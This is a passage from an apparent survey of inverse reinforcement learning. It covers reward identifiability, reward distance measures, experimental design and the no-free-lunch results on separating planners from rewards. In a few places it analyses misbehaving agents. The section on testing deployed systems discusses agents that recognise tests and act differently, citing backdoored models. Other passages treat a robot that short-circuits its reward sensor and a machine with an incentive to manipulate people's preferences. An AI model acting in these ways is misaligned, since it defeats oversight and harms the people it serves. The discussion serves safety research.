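exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

so mistakes are common when the returns are close and rare when they are far apart. The frequency of mistakes therefore measures the gap between the returns. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons with an empty fragment, in which nothing happens and the return is 0. A judge with β = 1 would prefer the corridor's exit move to the empty fragment 73% of the time, and log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, the reward for the exit. Repeating this for every possible move gives the whole reward function.

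A perfect judge always prefers the exit move, whether its reward is 1 or 1,000. The observer learns which option is better but not by how much, unless the environment happens to contain an exact tie. For example, suppose an environment has one state, two actions with rewards of 1 and 1.9, and a discount rate of 0.9. Taking the smaller reward twice is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the larger one once. A perfect judge would call this a tie, which fixes the ratio of the rewards at 1.9. But if the only rewarded move happens once and everything afterwards earns 0, the judge's answers are compatible with any positive reward.

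Choices between gambles can show how much better one outcome is than another, even when the judge's choices contain no noise. Suppose a perfect judge is indifferent between getting a middling outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst. The middling outcome's return is then 40% of the way from the worst to the best. This is the standard argument of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, and it fixes the returns up to a change of units and an added constant.

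Noise in people's choices is informative only if it has exactly the assumed form. People also misjudge because they are tired or have misunderstood the question, and how often they make these mistakes has little to do with the difference in reward between the options.

### Which evidence is good enough for which purpose

Most of the kinds of evidence in the table are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. With these kinds, all the rewards that fit the data have the same optimal policies, so any of them leads to the right actions. Noiseless comparisons of fragments are an exception. Suppose an agent must choose once between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. It should gamble, because the gamble's expected reward is 1.5. If the prize were 1.5 instead of 3, a perfect judge would rank the three outcomes in the same order, but the gamble's expected reward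 would be only 0.75. An agent that learned its reward from those rankings could therefore make the wrong choice.

Some sources are incomparable, meaning each determines something the other leaves open. The Q-function is unaffected by S'-redistribution but changes under shaping. Whole-trajectory returns are unaffected by shaping with a potential of zero at the start, but change if the reward for slipping does. Skalse and colleagues prove that two incomparable sources are always less ambiguous together than either is alone. In the slippery corridor with a start in room A, the Q-function and the returns together would fix the reward of every possible move. However, most sources seem to have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

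### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Someone who has inferred a reward function often needs to know how wrong it might be, not just whether it is equivalent to the true one. The numerical distance between the two doesn't measure this. Multiplying a reward function by a million changes its values greatly but doesn't change any decision. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, but the two rank behaviours in opposite orders.

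Training a policy on the inferred reward and watching what it does is also an unreliable test of that reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward can fail this test because the training went badly, and that a bad one can pass. If a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent goes to A, as the user wants, and the error stays hidden until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C over B.

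They proposed the first distance between rewards that requires no training, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It is a pseudometric, which, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, differs from an ordinary distance in that two different things can be at distance zero. The calculation begins by replacing each reward with a canonical version:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + average of [γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

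where S, A and S' are states and actions drawn at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s and lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the two effects cancel, and something similar happens for s'. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have the same canonical version. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen range of moves. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

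Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances with a similar recipe, which also removes S'-redistribution. Canonicalise each reward, divide by its size so that units don't matter, and take the distance between the results. One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy π and compute

c(R)(s, a) = expected [R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] − V(s)

with V the value of π under R. This is the advantage function of π.

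For the corridor, let π be the policy that chooses "go" in both rooms. Both "go" actions then have a canonical reward of 0, and only the rewards for the other two actions matter.

| Reward | Stay | Back | After dividing by size | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for leaving | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.43, −0.90 | 0 |
| −1 for every move | −0.81 | −1.71 | −0.43, −0.90 | 0 |
| 1 for leaving, 0.05 for staying, −3 for going back | −0.04 | −3.19 | −0.01, −1.00 | 0.43 |
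| −1 for leaving | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.43, 0.90 | 2 |

A distance of zero means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. The prize and the penalty rank them in the same order in the corridor. The third reward has the same best policy as the original but ranks other policies differently.

### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the return that someone loses, by the true reward, through relying on the wrong one. Suppose a user switches from one policy to another because the inferred reward rates the new one at least as highly. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

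U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U depends on the environment and the chosen version of the distance, but not on the rewards. They also prove a bound in the other direction. For any two rewards, some switch of this kind loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance, again relative to the range of true returns. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

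The third reward in the table shows why the bound covers all policies and not just the best. One agent goes from A to B, where it tosses a coin to decide between leaving and going back. A second agent stays in A for ever. Starting from A, the first agent has a true return of about 0.76 and the second has 0, but under the third reward the first gets about −1.5 and the second gets 0.5. A user who trusted the third reward and switched from the first policy to the second would lose about 0.76 out of a possible 0.9, even though the third reward and the true reward have the same best policy. This is a realistic worry because training often stops short of the best policy.

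EPIC has its own guarantee, which Gleave and colleagues prove for optimal policies. The regret is at most 16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ), where K is large if the chosen weighting of moves gives little weight to those the policies make. The bound is loose. For a problem the size of the corridor, with three states, two actions and all moves weighted equally, the number multiplying the reward's size and the distance can be as high as 2,880.

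Skalse, Motwani and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that a reward can be enormous while the difference between the best and worst policies is tiny. EPIC's bound is then too loose to rule out ending up with the worst policy. They also show that EPIC can assign a positive distance to rewards that rank all policies identically. However, EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's transition probabilities, so its bound still applies if they change. It also counts impossible moves, so it would give the prize and the penalty a distance above zero because of the side door. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this feature because a learned reward is unreliable on moves that were missing from its training data, and proposes an alternative, DARD, that uses the transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues accept that EPIC gives no lower bound,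 and note that no distance could give one for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good, so optimising the wrong reward does no harm.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the matching version of their own distance, which rose to 0.873 with a different way of measuring size and distance. Such choices matter a good deal, and one alternative lowered EPIC's correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, but their absolute size is not very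 informative.

### Choosing when several rewards remain

Suppose the data have run out and several rewards still fit. Most algorithms return one of them and proceed as if it were the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer whose worst-case loss is smallest:

choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all remaining rewards r

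Here x is whatever the user needs, such as a policy or a prediction, and L(r, x) is the loss from using x if r is the true reward. They call the worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for that purpose. It measures how much loss could result from disagreement among the remaining rewards, rather than just whether they disagree.

In the corridor example, an observer has seen an optimal agent walk out, knows that every reward lies between 0 and 1, and wants to estimate how much the agent loses by staying in A for one step. The true loss is 0.09, but the inequalities for optimal behaviour allow any value from 0 to about 0.11. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.056, which can't be wrong by more than 0.056. A reward function chosen arbitrarily from those that remain could give an estimate that is wrong by 0.11. These error bounds depend heavily on the assumption that rewards lie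 between 0 and 1. Without it, the loss could be any amount, and no estimate would have a finite worst-case error.

Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that estimates how much better one policy is than another. Its estimate is the midpoint between the lowest and highest values allowed by the reward functions that fit the evidence. They tested it on a simulated three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle, worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to an imaginary user called Alice. The task was to estimate how much she would prefer always steering right to always steering left, and the true figure was 0.39. One demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories left a range from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned 0.2, which was guaranteed to be within 0.82 of the true figure, whereas an arbitrary value from that range could have been off by as much as 1.64. Because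 the range includes zero, the six pieces of evidence did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

If the user wants a reward function as the answer, the robust choice is the one whose largest distance from any candidate is smallest. The evidence may already have ruled that function out. It may be a sensible choice for limiting losses, but it would be a poor description of the agent's goal.

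## Observing the agent in more environments

An observer who has learned all they can from one environment may still be able to move the agent to another. Amin and Singh treat IRL as a series of experiments. The observer sets up an environment, watches an optimal agent act in it, discards the rewards that don't fit its behaviour, and repeats.

They give the example of an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows it. An experimenter can move the walls to find out that y is rewarding. Another layout shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

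### Ambiguity that no experiment removes

Amin and Singh prove that two rewards that depend only on the state have the same optimal policies in every possible environment exactly when they differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. They call this ambiguity representational, and they call any other ambiguity experimental because some experiment could remove it.

The zero reward also remains possible after any number of experiments, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like one with a goal. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

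### Finding a reward with gambles

An experimenter who can make any action lead to any state, with any probability, needs very few experiments. To compare two states, the experimenter gives the agent one action that keeps it where it is and another that moves it to the other state. The agent's choice reveals which state has the higher reward. One environment can contain many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, about seven experiments find the best state and another seven find the worst.

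The rewards are scaled so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for ever and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The gamble is worth 1 − α per step. If the agent accepts it at α = 0.5, the state's reward is at most 0.5, and the experimenter tries α = 0.75 there next. Each experiment halves the remaining range for all the states at once, so seven more are enough to find every reward to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

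This procedure requires an agent that acts optimally in every environment, so the agent must know the odds of each gamble. Its reward must depend only on the state and stay the same throughout. Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter has this much control over the environment.

For an experimenter with a fixed list of environments, they propose a greedy rule that chooses the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining possible rewards, whatever the agent does. They tested an approximate version in simulated 10 × 10 mazes where the experimenter could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was above 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried. After 25 mazes, the largest error was 0.27 with the greedy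 rule and 0.97 with the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

Amin and Singh continued this work with Nan Jiang in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They wanted the inferred reward to work on new tasks, and they point out that earlier research with several environments had aimed to imitate good behaviour in those environments.

### Two environments and an agent that makes mistakes

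Cao and colleagues show that two environments can be enough if the agent is entropy-regularised, which is another name for the maximum-causal-entropy agents of the previous section. Such an agent's policy π satisfies

(1/β) log π(a|s) = f(s, a) + γ × expected V(S') − V(s)

where f is the reward for taking action a in state s, and V includes the bonus for random choices. An observer who knows β can measure the left-hand side. Rearranging gives the reward:

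f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(S')

As before, the observer can't find V, so one environment leaves one free number for each state.

Now suppose the observer also sees the agent in a second environment, or sees another agent with the same reward but a different discount rate. The reward f is the same in both cases, so the two expressions for it must be equal:

(1/β) log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ × expected V₁(S') = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ × expected V₂(S')

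There is one such equation for each state and action, and there are only two unknowns for each state. If two different pairs of value functions both satisfy all the equations, subtracting one set from the other removes the policies. The differences between the value functions, w₁ and w₂, must then satisfy

w₁(s) − γ₁ × expected w₁(S') = w₂(s) − γ₂ × expected w₂(S')

Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if this is possible only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. If w₁ equals c in every state, the two candidate rewards differ by c − γ₁c for every state and action, so the observer knows the reward up to a constant. If no reward satisfies the equations, the agent doesn't fit the assumed model.

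The corridor shows why a second discount rate helps. Giving room B a potential of 2 leaves the advantages unchanged at a discount rate of 0.9, but not at 0.5.

| Discount rate | Reward | Advantage of staying | Advantage of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Original | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | Shaped | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| 0.5 | Original | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | Shaped | −0.65 | −0.35 |

With a discount rate of 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational agent with the original reward stays more often than it goes back, and one with the shaped reward does the opposite. An optimal agent walks straight out with either reward at either discount rate, so observing it at the second rate doesn't help identify its reward.

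The environments must also differ enough for the observer to measure the effect. If the discount rates are 0.9 and 0.89, the original and shaped rewards still have the same advantages at 0.9, and at 0.89 their advantages differ by only 0.002 for staying and 0.018 for going back. With β = 10, the observer would need to see more than a thousand visits to room B to detect even the larger difference reliably. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the equations are close to having other solutions, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward.

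### One environment with a deadline

Kim and colleagues prove in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a single environment can be enough if the agent has a deadline. They consider maximum-entropy agents that make a fixed number of moves, each with only one possible outcome. The agent's behaviour then depends on how many moves remain, so the observer sees it solve a series of slightly different problems.

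Suppose the agent is in room A of the corridor with one move left. Under the original reward it has nothing to gain, so it stays in A or moves to room B equally often. Under the shaped reward it gets 1.8 for entering B, and the episode ends before it can incur the penalty of 2 for leaving, so with β = 10 it almost always moves to B. Shaping rewards normally cancel out over an episode, but here the deadline ends the episode in a state whose potential is not zero.

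Their result assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state-action pair to any other. Given a long enough deadline, the observer can then identify the reward up to a constant exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop the agent can make.

Imagine two rooms connected by several doors, where every action takes the agent to the other room, so every loop has an even length. Adding 5 to the reward for every move out of the first room doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because it leaves that room on every second move whatever it does. Its behaviour therefore can't reveal whether the reward includes the extra 5. An option to stand still would fix this by creating a loop of length one. For this reason, Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who study mice in mazes to let the mice stay where they are.

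Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with random outcomes, provided each state offers enough actions with different effects. Without that condition, the result can fail. If the next room is random whatever the agent does, the agent can't act on a preference for one room, so the observer can't detect the preference. The observer must also know the deadline and any reward for the final state, and must watch many episodes to see how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches.

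### From one environment to another

The rewards in all these results depend at most on the state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state, and prove that evidence from one environment may then imply almost nothing about another. We can assign any expected reward in the second environment to each action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two, and some reward function will produce all of those values while still fitting the evidence from the first.

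Take the slippery floor again, where "go" succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose the expected reward for this action is 0, and the agent moves to a corridor where it slips half the time. To give "go" an expected reward of 10 there, the reward x for arriving and the reward y for slipping must satisfy

0.8x + 0.2y = 0 and 0.5x + 0.5y = 10

The solution is x ≈ −6.67 and y ≈ 26.67. The general proof works the same way, because two different probability distributions give two independent equations, which always have a solution. The theorem applies to the Q-function and to anything an observer could calculate from it, including the policies of optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents.

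The theorem allows rewards of any size, however. If the chance of slipping rose only from 0.2 to 0.21, an expected reward of 10 would require x = −200 and y = 800. An observer who knew that all rewards lay between −1 and 1 could conclude that this change in the floor altered the expected reward by at most 0.02.

Even when the reward depends only on the state and the action, behaviour in one environment can be misleading. In the corridor, an agent whose rewards equal the advantages behaves exactly like the prize-seeking agent. Suppose someone swaps where "go" and "stay" lead in room A.

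| Action in room A | Leads to, originally | Leads to, after the swap | Original reward | Advantage as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | B | A | 0 | 0 |
| stay | A | B | 0 | −0.09 |

An optimal agent with the original reward now presses "stay" to reach room B and then leaves, for a return of 0.9. An agent with the advantages as its reward presses "go" in room A forever, because this gives a return of 0 and the route through B gives −0.09. Its return under the original reward is 0.

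In the original corridor, the observer can't tell whether the −0.09 is for the action "stay" or for remaining in room A, because the two always occur together. If it is for remaining in A, the agent still walks out after the swap. Watching the agent in the swapped corridor would show which it is.

Observing the agent in both corridors wouldn't settle everything. Suppose another agent gets a reward of −0.1 for every action except "go" in room B, and no prize for leaving. Its reward is the original one shaped with a potential of 1 in both rooms, so it behaves like the prize-seeking agent in both corridors and makes the same mistakes. The two corridors are therefore not value-distinguishing. In a third corridor, where "stay" in room A leads straight out, the optimal penalised agent is indifferent between "stay" and "go" because it loses 0.1 either way, whereas the prize-seeking agent chooses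 "go". If an entropy-regularised agent's β is known, the three corridors together determine all four rewards.

### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far the agent has always known how its environment works. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that acts on its own world model, its beliefs about what causes what. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise but can't see the model. The paper assumes the agent is grounded, meaning it has correct beliefs about the effect of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it.

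In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of them and treatment 0 works for only one. Should an observer expect the AI to choose treatment 1 for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure?

The data don't show how the other three types would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. With good blood pressure, treatment 1 might work for two to five of the five types, and treatment 0 for one to four. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1's success rate is anywhere from 0.4 lower to 0.8 higher than treatment 0's. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the data but recommend different treatments for the new patients. The observer can't tell which treatment the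 AI will choose, even though the observer knows the AI's goal and the AI's beliefs about the original patients are correct.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Prediction is easier when the conditions in the new environment were already common in the old one. In the medical example, if more than two thirds of the original patients had had good blood pressure, and the treatments had the same success rates among them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. They also prove that behaviour alone can't establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

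So even an observer who has identified the reward perfectly cannot predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment without also knowing what the agent believes about that environment.

### Recovering beliefs from known goals

Behaviour can reveal beliefs if the observer can give the agent many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reverse the usual IRL problem by recovering the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy and goals.

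Their method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which it pursues. To learn how slippery a floor is, for example, an observer could ask the agent to slip either at most k times in 100 attempts or more than k times. A competent agent pursues whichever goal it is more likely to achieve. If the chance of slipping is 0.2, its choice should change when k is about 20.

They describe an agent by the longest sequence of subgoals it can handle, n, and by its failure rate δ, the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If the true probability of a transition is p, the error in the recovered probability is at most

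√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.2 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.057 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. An agent that can handle long sequences therefore reveals a fairly accurate model even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

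They tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length they tried, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The method needs an environment in which the agent can see the full state and reach any state from any other. It recovers the true dynamics, which may differ from what the agent believes them to be. To recover the agent's beliefs, the observer must instead assume that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. In either case, the observer has to know which goal the agent is pursuing.

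The method uses only behaviour, so it also raises the baseline against which interpretability should be compared. If a researcher finds an accurate model of the environment inside an agent that meets these conditions, enough behavioural tests would have revealed the same model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that probes might succeed where their method fails, for example with an agent that understands its environment but plans badly.

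### Testing a deployed AI system

Developers can usually test a deployed AI system in as many environments as these methods require. They can copy the system, reset it and run it in thousands of simulations, while the gambling procedure needs only about 21 experiments for 100 states. They can also impose deadlines and change what each action does, but they usually can't change the agent's discount rate, if it has anything that corresponds to one.

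It is harder to ensure that the agent understands each environment. The gambling procedure works only if the agent knows the odds. A tester could state them in a prompt, but the agent might not believe the prompt or might misjudge the gamble. Unfamiliar environments are the most informative about the reward, but the agent is also most likely to make mistakes in them. If it goes to y instead of x, it may prefer y, or it may have failed to find the way to x. Asking it to go to x would show whether it can, provided it tries.

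An agent that recognises tests creates a different problem. Formally, whether the agent detects a test is part of the state, so its reward can differ between states where it detects a test and states where it doesn't. If it recognises every test, the tester never observes it in the second kind of state, and its reward there could be almost anything. More tests of the same kind can't help, just as more prompts dated 2023 would not have revealed the hidden behaviour of the models that Hubinger and colleagues trained. A useful test must be one the agent can't distinguish from real use.

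If a tester doesn't know how an agent's mistakes depend on its reward function, they may learn no more about that function by observing the agent in many environments than by observing it in one.

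## Separating values from planning errors: the no-free-lunch results

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows the agent's planner, for example that it is optimal, or Boltzmann-rational with a known β. Nobody knows the planner for people or for most trained networks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumed good planning would have to conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

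In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that an observer trying to infer both the planner and the reward cannot use behaviour alone to separate them, and that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

### A policy is a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann write a policy π as p(R), the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. They consider agents that always take the same action in the same state, with rewards between −1 and 1 that depend on the state and the action. The observer knows the environment and the agent's whole policy, so can predict everything the agent will do. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

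The first no-free-lunch theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

The policy therefore rules out no reward function. The corridor agent may want the prize and plan perfectly, or it may want to stay in room A forever and walk out by mistake every time. The two inequalities would rule out a reward for staying, but they apply only if we assume the agent plans optimally.

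Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help either. Even if an observer recorded the agent's policy in every possible corridor, a planner that returns those same policies whatever the reward would still fit. Amin and Singh can narrow down the reward with their experiments only because they assume an optimal planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see the problem as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

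### What a wrong reward could cost

Armstrong and Mindermann give a bound on the performance of a machine that has to act on someone's behalf without knowing their reward function. The bound comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studies agents that see a distorted version of their true reward. In one of its examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any distortion is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the high one in the shower or the lower one for baking cakes.

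The bound is that for every policy π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π' and R of Reg(π', R)

where Reg(π, R) is the regret from following π instead of the best policy when the true reward is R. However cautious the machine is, its worst case is at least half as bad as the worst case of any policy.

The proof pairs each reward R with its negative, −R, which fits the evidence equally well. Let M and m be the highest and lowest possible returns under R, and let V be the return of the machine's policy under R. The policy's regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2.

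In the corridor example, suppose the reward for leaving is either 1 or −1, and the machine has no information about which. Starting from room A, leaving at once is worth 0.9 or −0.9, and never leaving is worth 0. Either choice could therefore fall 0.9 short of the best policy. If the machine tosses a coin to decide between leaving at once and staying forever, its average loss is 0.45 under either reward, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

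Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because allowing every distortion removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. They take the result as a reason to be precise about that connection.

Uncertainty about the planner can also give a machine an incentive to manipulate people. Manipulative advertisements make people buy products, and an observer who assumes that buyers are rational will conclude that they like the products. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that is almost certain what a person wants, but assigns a small probability ε to the hypothesis that whatever the person pursues after manipulation is what they really want.

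Suppose someone walks out of the corridor for the prize, and this machine could make them also want to enter room B, with a reward of 1, and hate going back, with a reward of −1. The person would still walk out, which is worth 0.9 by the old reward and 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by the new one. With ε = 0.01, the manipulation is worth 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1.9 = 0.91 to the machine, slightly more than leaving the person alone. The machine would gain more if the person planned badly, because it could also correct their mistakes by taking control of their behaviour.

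### Preferring the simplest explanation

A planner that returns the same policy for every reward looks contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward, because some of them are among the simplest.

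They construct three such pairs, which they call degenerate. The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward, so they can pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and they pair it with a reward of 1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and they pair it with the negative of the greedy planner's reward function.

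A fourth construction applies to any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), so that −p minimises the return if p maximises it. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so (−p, −R) fits the behaviour too.

Each pair below predicts that the corridor agent will walk straight out. The last column shows what a competent helper starting in room A would do if it took the reward to be the agent's true one.

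| Planner | Reward | Why the agent walks out | What the helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for leaving, 0 otherwise | Leaving at once has the highest return | Walk out |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | It would do so with any reward | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for "go" in either room, 0 otherwise | "Go" has the highest immediate reward | Pace between the rooms for ever |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for "go" in either room, 0 otherwise | "Go" has the lowest immediate reward | Stay in A for ever |
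| Return-minimising | −1 for leaving, 0 otherwise | Leaving at once has the lowest return | Never leave |

The helper with the greedy planner's reward paces because it gets 1 each time it goes from A to B. Pacing earns about 5.26 in total, compared with 1.9 for walking out.

By Proposition 7, each degenerate pair is at most a small constant c more complex than the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the policy π. This is because a short program can apply p to R to get π, and a few more lines can turn π into either the indifferent planner or the reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does. The greedy planner is also short, since it only searches for the largest number in a list. By Proposition 8, the complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) also differ by at most c, because converting one pair to the other takes only two minus signs.

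The size of c depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the program for the sensible pair is the single character "0" and the program for every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into a degenerate or sign-flipped one never adds more than c to its complexity. They argue that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

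The argument works only if c is small compared with the complexity of the policy. This is plausible for a human, but not for the corridor agent. Its policy is just "go" in both rooms, so the choice of language could easily determine which of the five pairs has the shortest program.

Even a small c can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But whether maximising or minimising takes more bits depends on the programming language, so an observer who used this prior to reject the sign-flipped pair would in effect be using the choice of language to decide what someone wants.

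### The conjecture about human values

The two propositions don't imply that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It could be just as simple, in which case the observer couldn't use simplicity to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that for human beings it is considerably more complex, which would make a simplicity prior favour the wrong answers. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. A proof would be difficult because "sensible" here means "in line with human judgements about rationality", which nobody has defined formally.

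One argument is that a sensible account of a person has to contain a lot of detail about their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account would need to specify the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

That detail might already be implicit in the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that separating the biases from the preferences takes information that the policy doesn't contain. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions affects what people say about their own values. Different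 people would therefore divide the same policy into different planners and rewards. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple rule for making this division and have not found one.

These arguments are reasonable for people but weaker for simpler agents. The shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be a search procedure and a reward for winning, which is also the sensible pair. The degenerate pairs would then be only as simple as the sensible one, not simpler. The sign-flipped pair would still be a problem, because Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture.

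### Knowing how the agent came about

A developer who trained a network has the training code, the data and the training reward. A program that reruns the training outputs the network's policy, and it may be far shorter than a list of what the network does in every situation. But the indifferent planner becomes shorter by the same amount, because it can also rerun the training and return the resulting policy, whatever reward it is given. Every compatible pair has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so a shorter description of the policy doesn't favour any of them.

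The training process is a planner in the formal sense, since it turns each reward a developer might choose into a policy. The training process and the training reward therefore form a pair compatible with the trained policy. The developer can test the planner by training again with a different reward. If this produces a different policy, the training process is not indifferent. The test shows how training responds to rewards, but it doesn't show what the finished network pursues.

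Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar idea about humans. Many biases may be good ways of using limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved, and an observer could use this to judge which planners are likely. They object that the idea seems extremely difficult to apply and that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Penalising slow programs

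The greedy pair is inefficient because the planner has to check each action in turn to find the one with a reward of 1, and each check runs the whole policy again. An observer might therefore try to exclude the pair by penalising running time as well as program length. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds running time to program length and one that adds the logarithm of running time.

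Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Running a sensible planner on a sensible reward is also a way of computing the policy, so the sensible pair can't score much better than the best program for the policy. The greedy pair is not excluded either if planners have access to the source code of the reward function, because the planner can then recognise code that means "1 if π would do this" and run π just once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof.

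Limiting only the reward's complexity leaves the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, would exclude all three, but it could still allow a mixture, such as the indifferent pair in room A and the greedy pair in room B. None of these rules excludes the sign-flipped pair either, since adding minus signs takes almost no space or time.

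### The assumptions people share

People judge one another's motives and often agree. Because the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

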